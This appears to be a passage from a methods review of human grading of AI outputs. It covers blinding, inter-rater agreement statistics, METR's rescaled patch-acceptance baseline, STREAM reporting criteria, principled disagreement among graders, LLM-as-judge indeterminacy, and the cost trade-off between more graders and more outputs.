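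Both sources had a median score of 4 out of 5 for fidelity to the patient's record, one of the 13 items, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two other physicians checked each clinical statement against the record, and a third settled disagreements. They found "hallucinations", mostly unsupported guesses presented as facts about the patient, in 19 of the 70 AI texts and none of the physician-written texts.

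The published table numbers the 13 items without naming them. If the numbers follow the order in which Xie and colleagues list the topics, the ICC for fidelity was 0.87. The rheumatologists had the full case data, so they could have caught the invented facts. They may have noticed some, since they scored the AI texts slightly lower on fidelity. They may also have marked the physicians down for omissions, which occurred in 14 physician texts and 6 AI texts. Two sources with different faults can receive similar fidelity scores, even when the graders agree closely.

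### Repeating a panel's work with different experts

A panel that discusses each output until it agrees produces one grade per output, which leaves no separate grades within the panel to compare. To test this process, researchers need a second panel to grade the same outputs without hearing the first panel's discussion.

In *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), two panels of eight physicians, one from a hospital in Beijing and one from a hospital in Lhasa, scored four AI models' answers to 80 questions about health at high altitude. The physicians saw only a letter in place of each model's name. Each panel discussed every answer and agreed on scores from 0 to 10 for comprehensiveness, accuracy, relevance and clarity.

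| Model | Beijing or Lhasa panel 1, average | Panel 2, average | ICC for one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.53 | 7.63 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 7.33 | 7.37 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.88 | 6.94 | 0.82 |
| Tencent HY 2.0 | 6.06 | 6.36 | 0.81 |

Both panels ranked the models in the same order. The ICCs also understate how closely the panels agreed, because each covers a single model's answers, most of which were similar in quality. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had the lowest ICC, the difference between the two panels' scores for an answer had a standard deviation of only about a third of a point.

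The Tencent figure depends heavily on one answer, to question 34, which the model failed and both panels scored 1 out of 10. A shared low score like this can raise the ICC even if the panels differ over ordinary answers. Without that answer, the ICC would be about 0.65, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

These results are good evidence that the panels' scores were repeatable, but they don't show that discussion helped. The average of eight physicians' separate scores would reach the same ICC, 0.66 to 0.82, if each physician's own ICC were only 0.20 to 0.36. He and colleagues report only the panels' scores, so readers can't compare them with such an average. In the experiment with mock grant panels described earlier, which included scores from before the meeting, different panels agreed less after discussion than before.

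Comparing two panels also can't reveal a change that affects both. Two weeks later, the same panels scored a version of DeepSeek R1 that could consult four textbooks. Its median score was 8.00, compared with 7.63 for the original. The panels didn't know which system they were scoring, but they scored its answers separately from the earlier batch. If both panels had become more generous in the meantime, they would still have agreed. Mixing some of the original DeepSeek answers into the second batch would have tested for this.

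New graders can also produce a very different result. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether later papers had carried out predicted research. One human check used reconciled labels. In a later check, eight people labelled examples without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and the results changed greatly. Fleiss' kappa was 0.135 on the 30 examples that at least two of them had labelled. Reconciliation may not explain the change, because the two checks differed in several ways and the eight people had only brief instructions. But with agreement that low, neither set of labels can safely be treated as correct.

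### METR's baseline of merged human patches

METR's March 2026 study of AI-written patches compared its graders' decisions with those that open-source projects had already made. The graders, who were maintainers, accepted 68% of the 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR had told them that some of the patches came from people, but not which ones.

The projects had accepted all 47 patches, so kappa, an ordinary agreement statistic, would be 0 whatever the maintainers decided. METR instead treated 68% as the best score its grading process could give and divided the AI models' acceptance rates by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a rescaled score of 50%.

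On average, the AI models' success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower by the maintainers' verdicts than by the automated tests. The rescaling reduced this gap, which is the main result, to 24.2 points. Together the two figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, counting any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

Rescaling treats the 68% as exact, although it comes from only 47 patches. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

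| Baseline | AI acceptance after rescaling | Gap from the automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 42% | 16 points |
| 68% | 33% | 24 points |
| 80% | 28% | 29 points |
| No rescaling | 23% | 35 points |

The gap is large in every row. It would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, which is well outside the interval. The conclusion that the test pass rate overstates how many patches maintainers would accept is therefore much better supported than the 24-point figure.

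Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share *b* of the patches that deserve rejection, the share that deserves acceptance is

**(share accepted − *b*) / (0.68 − *b*)**

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The rescaling assumes that *b*, the share of undeserving patches that maintainers accept, is zero, which implies that 58% of those AI patches deserved acceptance. If *b* is 10%, only 51% did, and the rescaling is too generous to the AI models. METR could have estimated *b* by having the maintainers also review some human patches that the projects had turned down.

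The rescaling also assumes that maintainers are as likely to accept a good AI patch as a good human one, which may understate the AI models' results. Maintainers may have remembered some of the human patches or recognised them as code already in the project. Good AI patches might also be closer to the borderline, where maintainers are more likely to reject them. If maintainers accepted only 60% of good AI patches, the share of AI patches deserving acceptance would be 66%.

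A looser criterion needs less correction. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way there. By this criterion, the gap from the automated tests was 23.8 points, and rescaling by the 85% figure would reduce it to about 18. The maintainers' demands at the end of a review explain part of the original gap, but not most of it.

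### Moderate agreement and a clear winner

Low agreement matters less when the difference between two sources is large. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists, who diagnose and treat hearing problems. In each of 58 cases, the AI system and one of the audiologists held separate text consultations with the same simulated patient. Two graders from a group of four audiologists scored each transcript without being told its source. The group may have included some of the 17, but none of them graded their own consultations.

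The ICC was 0.57 for one grader and 0.73 for the average of two. Even so, the AI system scored higher in all 58 cases, with an average lead of 1.35 points on a five-point scale. To see whether one grader had produced this lead, Li and colleagues calculated it for each grader separately, then ran a leave-one-grader-out check, recalculating it with each grader's scores removed in turn.

| Grader | AI average | Human average | AI lead | AI lead without this grader |
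|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.81 | 3.62 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 4.01 | 3.37 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 4.77 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

The graders differed a lot in strictness. Grader 1's average score for the human consultations was almost the same as grader 4's for the AI ones. If grader 1 had scored only the human consultations and grader 4 only the AI ones, the AI system's lead would have been about 0.1. All four graders scored both kinds of consultation, which avoided this problem. In 115 instances, the same grader scored both consultations for a case, and in 107 of them the grader gave the AI system the higher score.

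Detecting the lead also depended on its size. The 95% interval extended about 0.2 points either side of the estimate, so with the same graders and cases, a lead of 0.15 points would have been indistinguishable from no lead.

The same study's secondary finding, that the AI system's lead was larger in Chinese (1.75 points) than in English (0.91), was much less secure because grader 3, whose scores gave the AI by far the largest lead, scored only Chinese consultations. Without grader 3, the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3 and the difference between the languages roughly halved. The scores cannot show whether grader 3 was unusually hard on the human audiologists or, as a native speaker, noticed real faults.

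Even the 0.57 overstates how well the graders could tell good consultations from bad ones. It covers AI and human consultations together, and the difference between those two groups accounts for about 60% of the variance in the averaged scores. A rough calculation that excludes this difference gives an ICC of only about 0.2 for one grader. The graders agreed that the AI consultations were better, but they agreed much less about which consultations were best within each group.

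A leave-one-grader-out check also can't detect a bias that all the graders share. The graders scored every consultation on a 21-item list, which the developers had also used to tune the AI system. The human audiologists never saw the list. One rule required the AI system to ask patients "Does this make sense?" after explaining test results, and the list gave credit for clear explanations. The rule may improve consultations, but the repeated phrase could also have helped graders recognise the AI system. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blinding the graders doesn't remove the circularity of tuning and testing on the same list. Grading with a different list would be a fairer test.

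### Agreement on separate questions

One agreement figure for a whole evaluation can hide large differences between its questions. In the informed-consent study, the ICC ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 across the 13 items, and four items missed the preset threshold of 0.70. These figures are for scores averaged over three graders. For one grader, the range would be about 0.27 to 0.94, so a hospital that had one rheumatologist review each text could rely on the scores for some items but not others.

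Some of this variation comes from the texts rather than from how hard the questions were to judge. If the item numbers follow the order of the topics, the 0.98 is for alternative treatments, where the AI texts had a median score of 5 and the physicians' texts a median of 1, a difference large enough for graders to agree on easily. The 0.53 would then be for an item on basic information, where the two sources scored almost the same, so small disagreements counted for more.

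In the audiology study, single-grader ICCs for the items ranged from 0.02 to 0.58. Pairs of graders agreed on whether follow-up was appropriate 83% to 100% of the time, yet the ICC for that item was only 0.33 because nearly every consultation passed. The most worrying result was an ICC of 0.10 for whether a consultation was free of invented information. The AI system and the human audiologists had nearly equal scores on this item, but the graders barely agreed on which consultations contained inventions, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the AI system invents no more than people do.

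Agreement between graders can also depend on whether an AI or a human produced the work. In the study of scientific peer review, Kim and colleagues found that two scientists agreed 94% of the time on whether an AI's criticism had enough evidence, and 84% of the time for a human's criticism. An organiser who measures agreement on only one of the two may therefore misjudge how many graders the other needs.

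### Whether source blinding changes agreement

No published experiment appears to have measured how closely graders agree on the same AI outputs with and without source blinding. The labelling experiments described earlier randomly assigned people to see labels or not, but their results show how often people chose the AI text, not how closely they agreed with each other.

Blinding can lower agreement as well as raise it. The five-point example shows this if half the outputs come from AI and half from people. If labels lead every grader to take half a point off AI work and add half a point to human work, the ICC for one grader rises from 0.53 to 0.58. If half the graders do this and the other half do the reverse, it falls to 0.47. Blinding removes the bias in both cases, which lowers agreement in the first and raises it in the second.

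In the closest experiment, which comes from medicine, 14 people graded 36 reports of pain research, and a random half of the graders worked blind (*Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials*, 1996). The blind scores were significantly lower and more consistent. This fits the idea that graders who knew a report's origin reacted to it in different ways, but low scores on a short scale can also look more consistent because they bunch at the bottom.

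Later work did not clearly confirm the difference in scores. According to *An overview of methodological approaches in systematic reviews*, a 2011 review of blinded and unblinded assessments found inconsistent results and no overall difference in scores. A 2019 review advised against blinding people who appraise study quality. Judging a trial report mostly means checking whether it describes particular methods, so a label might matter more when people grade the overall quality of a chatbot's answer.

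*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) comes close to the missing experiment. It randomly assigned graders to see AI answers either as plain text or with their citations, and treated the citation group as secondary because citations can reveal which company's system wrote an answer. But citations also help graders check the answer, so either effect could explain a difference in agreement between the groups. A cleaner test would vary only whether graders saw the model's name.

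### What the STREAM standard asks evaluators to report

Readers often lack the information to make any of these checks. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* reviewed 24 studies, and only six clearly reported that the graders did not know the source. Ten gave an agreement statistic, and another five described a discussion or adjudication but gave no statistic.

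McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people to make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each worth one point, or half a point if a developer's report meets only the minimum. Three of them cover human graders:

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded | Qualifications and affiliations | Number of graders, how the organisers recruited them and any training |
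| How they graded | Instructions, and whether grading was blinded | Number of independent graders per item and how disagreements were settled |
| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a reason for not giving one, and any disagreement that could affect the conclusion |

These requirements would fill many of the gaps that the diabetes review found. The minimum for reporting agreement is weak, since a developer can meet it with one sentence saying that agreement was high. Full credit also allows a Spearman correlation, which doesn't measure differences in strictness between graders. Those differences matter because a strict grader might put an AI model below a danger threshold when a lenient one might put it above.

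STREAM also doesn't require developers to say whether they calculated the statistic before or after graders discussed their disagreements. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample of good practice, three graders differed on 23% of the questions, discussed each for 15 minutes, and dropped the 7% on which they still disagreed. The sample then reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 without saying which grades it used. A developer could calculate alpha after discussion, excluding the questions that graders couldn't agree on, and still receive full credit.

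## When graders disagree for good reasons

Averaging, voting and adjudication all assume that an output has one correct grade, so a grader who gives a different one has made an error. For qualities such as harmfulness, helpfulness or tone, this may be false. Two careful people can read the same answer, understand the instructions and still grade it differently. A single label then hides the fact that careful graders disagree about the output.

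Psychiatrists A and C, for example, often gave the same chatbot answer a 4 and a 2 for "boundaries" because their standards differed. Averaging their grades gives a 3. As Jafari and colleagues point out, such a midpoint reflects no individual expert's clinical judgment.

Full agreement among graders is often rare. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people graded each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. Some of the benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) saw low agreement on safety questions as an obstacle to a valid test. Others saw it as a sign that people hold different views of safety, which a good test should capture.

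### What a majority label deletes

Suppose 100 people judge whether two chatbot answers are harmful. All 100 call the first answer harmful, while 60 call the second harmful and 40 don't. Both answers get the majority label "harmful".

The label for the first answer is about as reliable as a label can be. For the second, three new graders from the same population would reach the opposite majority 35% of the time. The label also doesn't show who disagreed. If the graders came from two equal groups, the 60 votes could mean that each group split 60-40, or that 90% of one group objected and 30% of the other did. In the second case, the answer may be unsuitable for a product used mainly by the first group.

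Majority labels can also distort comparisons between chatbots. Suppose every answer from a given chatbot divides the graders in the same way:

| Chatbot | Graders who call each answer harmful | Answers labelled "harmful" by majority |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 100% |
| Y | 60% | 100% |
| Z | 40% | 0% |

By majority label, X and Y are equally bad and Z is perfect. The graders' verdicts put Y closer to Z than to X.

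*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a real split of about this size. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American graders, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. 70% of the 23 Black graders called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White graders. The 95% interval for that 34-point gap runs from about 7 to 60 points. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than the typical difference.

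### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

A 60-40 split doesn't show why people disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes graders who misunderstand the task, graders who interpret an unclear policy differently, and groups that prioritize different safety concerns. The remedies are, respectively, clearer instructions, a better policy, and a design that accommodates several views. Carelessness belongs with misunderstanding, since both produce grades that the grader wouldn't defend.

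You can often identify careless graders by how they work. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans grade 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 graders for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues, who analysed a larger set of the same data, also looked for graders who disagreed with the others unusually often. That test alone would also remove sincere dissenters, so they inspected each suspicious grader's answers before excluding anyone.

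A better test is to have graders grade the same items again, with their first grades hidden, and check whether they agree with themselves. Someone with unusual values should repeat their grades, while someone who clicked at random usually won't. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person who relabelled news texts this way reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 with their own earlier labels.

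Organisers can also ask graders to justify their grades. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label but had to explain each one. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

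One sentence in a pair said that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the other said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One grader called this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. That grader later rejected the explanation because the first sentence gives no upper limit, but two of the other graders accepted it.

Graders found errors of their own in 37.6% of the pairs. Removing the labels they no longer stood by raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and removing the labels that the other graders rejected raised it to 0.69. Some of that rise is automatic, since dropping unpopular labels removes disagreement whether or not the labels were wrong. But after graders withdrew their own mistakes, the pairs still had an average of 1.50 labels each, down from 1.76. The researchers had chosen pairs that earlier graders disagreed about, so ordinary material would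 probably have fewer errors and fewer defensible alternatives.

Testing on specific cases can reveal **an unclear rubric**. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores a rule by how much people disagree about whether it permits particular cases. For the school rule "students cannot use AI for their homework", one such case is a student using AI to quiz herself on course material.

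Another check is to compare graders who have the rubric with graders who have only their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
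| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than no definition, and both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. People given the short definition seem to have fallen back on their own views. If an organiser finds this pattern in a pilot, the rubric isn't guiding the graders. But the 0.78 doesn't mean that the earlier disagreement was all confusion. The detailed guidelines told people to apply a rule instead of their own opinion, so they could agree on the labels and still disagree about what is hateful.

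When graders understand the rubric and still stand by their grades, their disagreement reflects **a real difference in values or interpretation**. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for such differences in two datasets used to train chatbots. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found that graders preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair. They listed answer length for 38% of the disputes in one dataset and 44% in the other, errors in the answers for 14% and 24%, and unclear user requests for about a fifth.

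Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than grader mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers themselves. One answer may be much longer than the other without length deciding anyone's choice, and a person who prefers the short answer today might choose the long one next week.

### How much a grader's background matters

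If disagreement reflects different experiences, grades should differ between groups, but the evidence for this is mixed. Homan and colleagues analysed 1,340 conversations graded by 252 people in the United States and India. With other characteristics held constant, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of the two did. For example, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to. Age also mattered, although the paper's text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for its effect.

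*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports differences between groups in a larger sample of 1,095 Americans and Germans, who rated a chatbot's answers to questions involving gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Judging from the statistical model, these percentages appear to be changes in odds, not in points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed widely, with alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group the researchers examined.

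Graders can also disagree sharply without any visible difference between groups. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), 109 Americans rated the harms in a set of scenarios. The average reliability was only 0.07, yet ratings did not differ significantly by gender, race or age. With so few people, the study could have missed modest group differences, and it can't show whether the remaining disagreement was individual opinion or noise.

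Knowing a grader's background also does little to help predict that person's grades. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) added social and demographic information to programs that predict how individual graders label toxic comments, and the predictions did not improve significantly. An organiser has good reason to recruit a varied panel, but can't assume that one young woman's grades represent those of young women in general.

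The DICES data contain another large split, between the public and experts. The majority of the public graders disagreed with a trust and safety expert on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of them, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". This could be a difference in values, but the experts write the guidelines for such work and may have recognised violations that other people missed.

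### When one grader sees two defensible answers

A single person can also find more than one grade reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It arises when an output lacks context or when the instructions don't fully define a quality such as toxicity. Most evaluations use *forced choice*, where the grader must pick one answer. The alternative is a *response set*, where the grader marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

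The difference matters when an organiser chooses an AI judge by comparing its grades with people's. The first row below uses the paper's illustration, in which 30% of people find both answers defensible and split evenly when they have to choose. The two AI judges are invented, and their percentages show how often each would give an answer if asked about the same comment many times.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both defensible | Picks "toxic" if forced | Accepts "toxic" |
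|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

Judge 1 sees the comment exactly as people do but always picks "toxic" when both answers seem defensible. Judge 2 always considers only one answer defensible. Under forced choice, Judge 2 matches people perfectly and Judge 1 is off by 15 points. But if a website removes any comment that at least 40% of people would accept as toxic, Judge 1 makes the right decision and Judge 2 makes the wrong one.

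Collecting more forced choices wouldn't help, because people and Judge 2 both split 35-65 but for different reasons. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task tells graders what to do when several answers fit, for example by offering a clearly defined "maybe" option.

They then tested eight commercial AI models as judges on 11 grading tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They ran each model ten times per item in each format. The models differed greatly in how they handled items with two defensible answers. On one task about fluent writing, if a model had picked the negative answer, the estimated chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model.

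The choice of format sometimes changed which judge ranked best. On the toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but seventh of eight under forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice, but its decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were. On the fluency task, choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. On some other tasks, both methods picked the same judge.

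An important weakness of these results is that the datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model the response sets that people would have given. They assumed that someone who picked the negative answer had some chance of also accepting the positive one, kept that chance the same for every item in a task, and tried values across the range they had found for the AI models. The "true" best judge therefore depends on this assumption about people. When the assumed chance was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The proof that forced choice loses information is sound, but we won't know how much the loss matters in practice until somebody collects response sets from human graders.

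Guerdan and colleagues recommend defining the task fully where possible and collecting response sets where it isn't. An organiser who already has forced choices can collect both formats on a small sample. In the paper's simulations, 100 such items recovered nearly all of the benefit. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the full distribution of people's answers with the judge's, not just the majority answers.

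### Methods that keep every grade

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) uses the term "strong perspectivism" for keeping all the labels through both training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to store the share of graders who chose each answer. But this method doesn't record who disagreed, which an organiser may care about more.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a program trained to predict how each individual grader in a dataset would label a new comment. The user decides who should sit on the jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program repeatedly fills the seats with graders who fit that description, predicts their verdicts and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors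 as the original dataset implied, and using these juries changed 14% of the verdicts on comments. There is no independent answer to check the new verdicts against, so the study can't show whether they were better.

Researchers now also test programs on how well they predict disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the 2025 edition of a regular contest, which scored programs on predicting the split of grades and the grades individual graders gave, and no longer on matching a single correct label. One measure adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, so predicting 80-20 when the graders split 60-40 gives an error of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A program can do well on such a measure by reproducing careless grades along with sincere ones.

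Keeping the grades also matters in training. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models, the programs that predict which answer people would prefer, scored one answer above the other by about as much when graders disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every grader's choice. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each answer were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

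Ali and colleagues tested whether keeping disagreement improves the finished chatbot. They trained seven AI models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and had GPT-4o mini score the results:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One grader's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

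Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The second claim is doubtful because averaging the ratings, which also reduces each answer to one number, did almost as well as keeping them all. The benefit may come from preserving how toxic graders found an answer, which a majority vote among about three graders discards. The poor result from requiring full agreement has a simpler explanation, since that method discarded the roughly 85% of answers on which graders disagreed. The test measured toxicity with one AI judge, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots suited people with different values any better.

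Most evaluations also have too few graders to measure a split. If people in general divide 60-40 on an answer, three graders will be unanimous 28% of the time. Röttger and colleagues note that a representative picture of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of graders.

### The case for a single label

Defenders of a single label point out that somebody has to act on the grades. A website, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up. Röttger and colleagues argue that a company with a content policy needs its graders to apply that policy consistently. They also see an advantage in written guidelines, which outsiders can read and object to.

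However, needing a decision is a weak reason to delete the individual grades. A company can store all of them and apply a rule, such as removing anything that 30% of graders consider harmful. If it later decides the rule is too strict, it can change the threshold without paying for new grades. With only majority labels, it can't tell an answer that split graders 60-40 from one they agreed on unanimously.

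The stronger argument is that much disagreement is error, and an organiser who treats every unusual grade as a legitimate perspective will miss careless graders. The graders in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' experiment found that they had made errors in more than a third of the pairs. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) object to keeping every label because some labels will always be noise. Aroyo and colleagues, who created DICES to study sincere disagreement, acknowledge that they need better ways to distinguish it from mistakes and the effects of poor task design.

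Kraus and Kroll propose deciding how to treat disagreement by the type of question. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Classifying a picture can leave some ambiguity even with good instructions. Judging whether language is sexist draws on people's own beliefs, so they would train the graders and run a pilot to reduce errors, then keep the differences that remain. This seems right, though one evaluation can contain all of these types. For example, graders might judge both whether a chatbot gave the correct drug dose, which needs a single answer, and whether its tone was comforting, which may not.

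They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They describe researchers whose rules for classifying television violence were so strict that graders agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A strict rule on whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI could make psychiatrists A and C agree too. Someone would still have to decide whether that rule is right, and averaging a 4 and a 2 doesn't settle that.

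## What blinding and multiple graders cost

An organiser pays for blinding once per output, however many people grade it, while each extra grader costs about as much as the first. Blinding is therefore usually cheaper than adding graders, but it can remove things that matter to real users.

### The price of hiding the source

A short script can strip the model names from thousands of text answers and give each answer a code. Long documents take far more work to blind. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021), a team of 25 people redacted 1,200 applications to the US National Institutes of Health to hide who had written them. Each application took 2 to 8 hours to redact and another 2 to 4 hours to check, for a total of 4,800 to 14,400 hours. Graders still correctly named the applicant or research group for about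 22% of the redacted copies they read.

The redacted applications also scored slightly worse than the originals. Nakamura and colleagues discuss two explanations, which can't be told apart from the scores alone. Graders may have credited some applicants for their reputations, in which case redaction removed an error. Or the applicants may have written for readers who would know who they were, in which case redaction damaged the applications.

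In some AI evaluations, blinding takes an expert's time. *AI in the Hot Seat* (2026) compared seven AI models with five physicians on heart emergencies. A cardiologist edited the AI answers to match the physicians' style, removing disclaimers and conversational filler without changing the clinical content. The researchers then told the 30 graders that all twelve sets of answers came from doctors in training. The blinding was thorough, but it hid the disclaimers from the graders, and a disclaimer might stop a real user from acting on a bad answer.

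Blinding can also prevent graders from questioning the AI systems themselves. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians first questioned three AI systems directly about 25 real clinical problems, asking each system up to ten questions per problem. For the blinded stage, the physicians submitted 25 new problems. Researchers questioned the AI systems for them and gave every answer the same layout, length and style. The physicians' median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both stages.

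However, the two stages tested different products. The 75 blinded AI answers contained 1,091 citations, while the 75 that the physicians had obtained themselves contained 253. A researcher judged 86% of the citations in the blinded answers relevant, compared with 99% in the others. The equal ratings therefore don't show that knowing the source had no effect. A neutral interface, like the one on the French voting site Compar:IA, avoids much of this problem by letting people question a model directly without seeing its name.

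### What GDPval's grading cost

GDPval made nine comparisons per task over 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons for each AI model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. At that rate, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, and grading seven would take about 25,000 hours and cost about $1.2 million.

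These totals are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Median wages understate what experienced professionals charge, and the totals leave out recruitment and training. But graders could rank several outputs at once, and an expert who has already read the request and the reference files will probably grade the next output faster. If every session had covered all seven models and still taken 109 minutes, the evaluation would have cost $170,000.

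Grading a task can cost more than completing it. A professional took 404 minutes on average to complete one of these tasks, worth $361, while nine grades at $86 each cost $774.

### More outputs or more graders per output

A model's average score is uncertain because its outputs vary in quality and because the grades contain noise. Call the two variances V(output) and V(noise). If *K* people grade an output independently, averaging their grades reduces the noise variance to V(noise)/*K*. The output's average grade then has a variance of V(output) + V(noise)/*K*, and averaging over *N* outputs divides this by *N*:

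**Variance of the mean score = V(output) / N + V(noise) / (NK)**

*NK* is the total number of grades, so a fixed budget also fixes the second term. The first term is smallest when each output has only one grader, because that allows the most outputs. The table shows this for 600 grades, with V(output) = 1 and V(noise) = 2.

| Graders per output | Outputs | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
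| 1 | 600 | 0.0050 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.0067 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.0083 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.0133 | 0.115 |

To match the precision of the first row with three graders per output, a team would need 333 outputs and about 1,000 grades.

The calculation assumes that outputs cost nothing. If they do cost something, the number of graders that gives the most precision for the money is

**K = √[V(noise) / V(output) × cost of an output / cost of a grade]**

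In GDPval, each new task needs a professional's work for comparison, which costs about $361, and each grade costs about $86. With the same invented variances, *K* is √(2 × 361/86) = 2.9, so three graders would be about right for testing one model. If seven models share the same human work, each additional grader per output adds seven grades per task, and *K* falls to 1.1.

GDPval's graders could also have covered more outputs for each task. Grading nine outputs once each takes as many grades as grading three outputs three times each, and would give a more precise average. The extra outputs would have been cheap, since the published cost ratio implies that each GPT-5 output cost about 76 cents. But with only one grader per output, Patwardhan and colleagues could not have measured how well experts agreed, or compared the automated grader with that figure.

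### When extra graders are worth the money

If outputs are scarce, the organiser can't spend the budget on more of them. With 50 outputs and the same variances, going from one grader per output to three reduces the variance of the result from 0.060 to 0.033. Adding more graders can't reduce it below 0.020, because the 50 outputs may not be typical.

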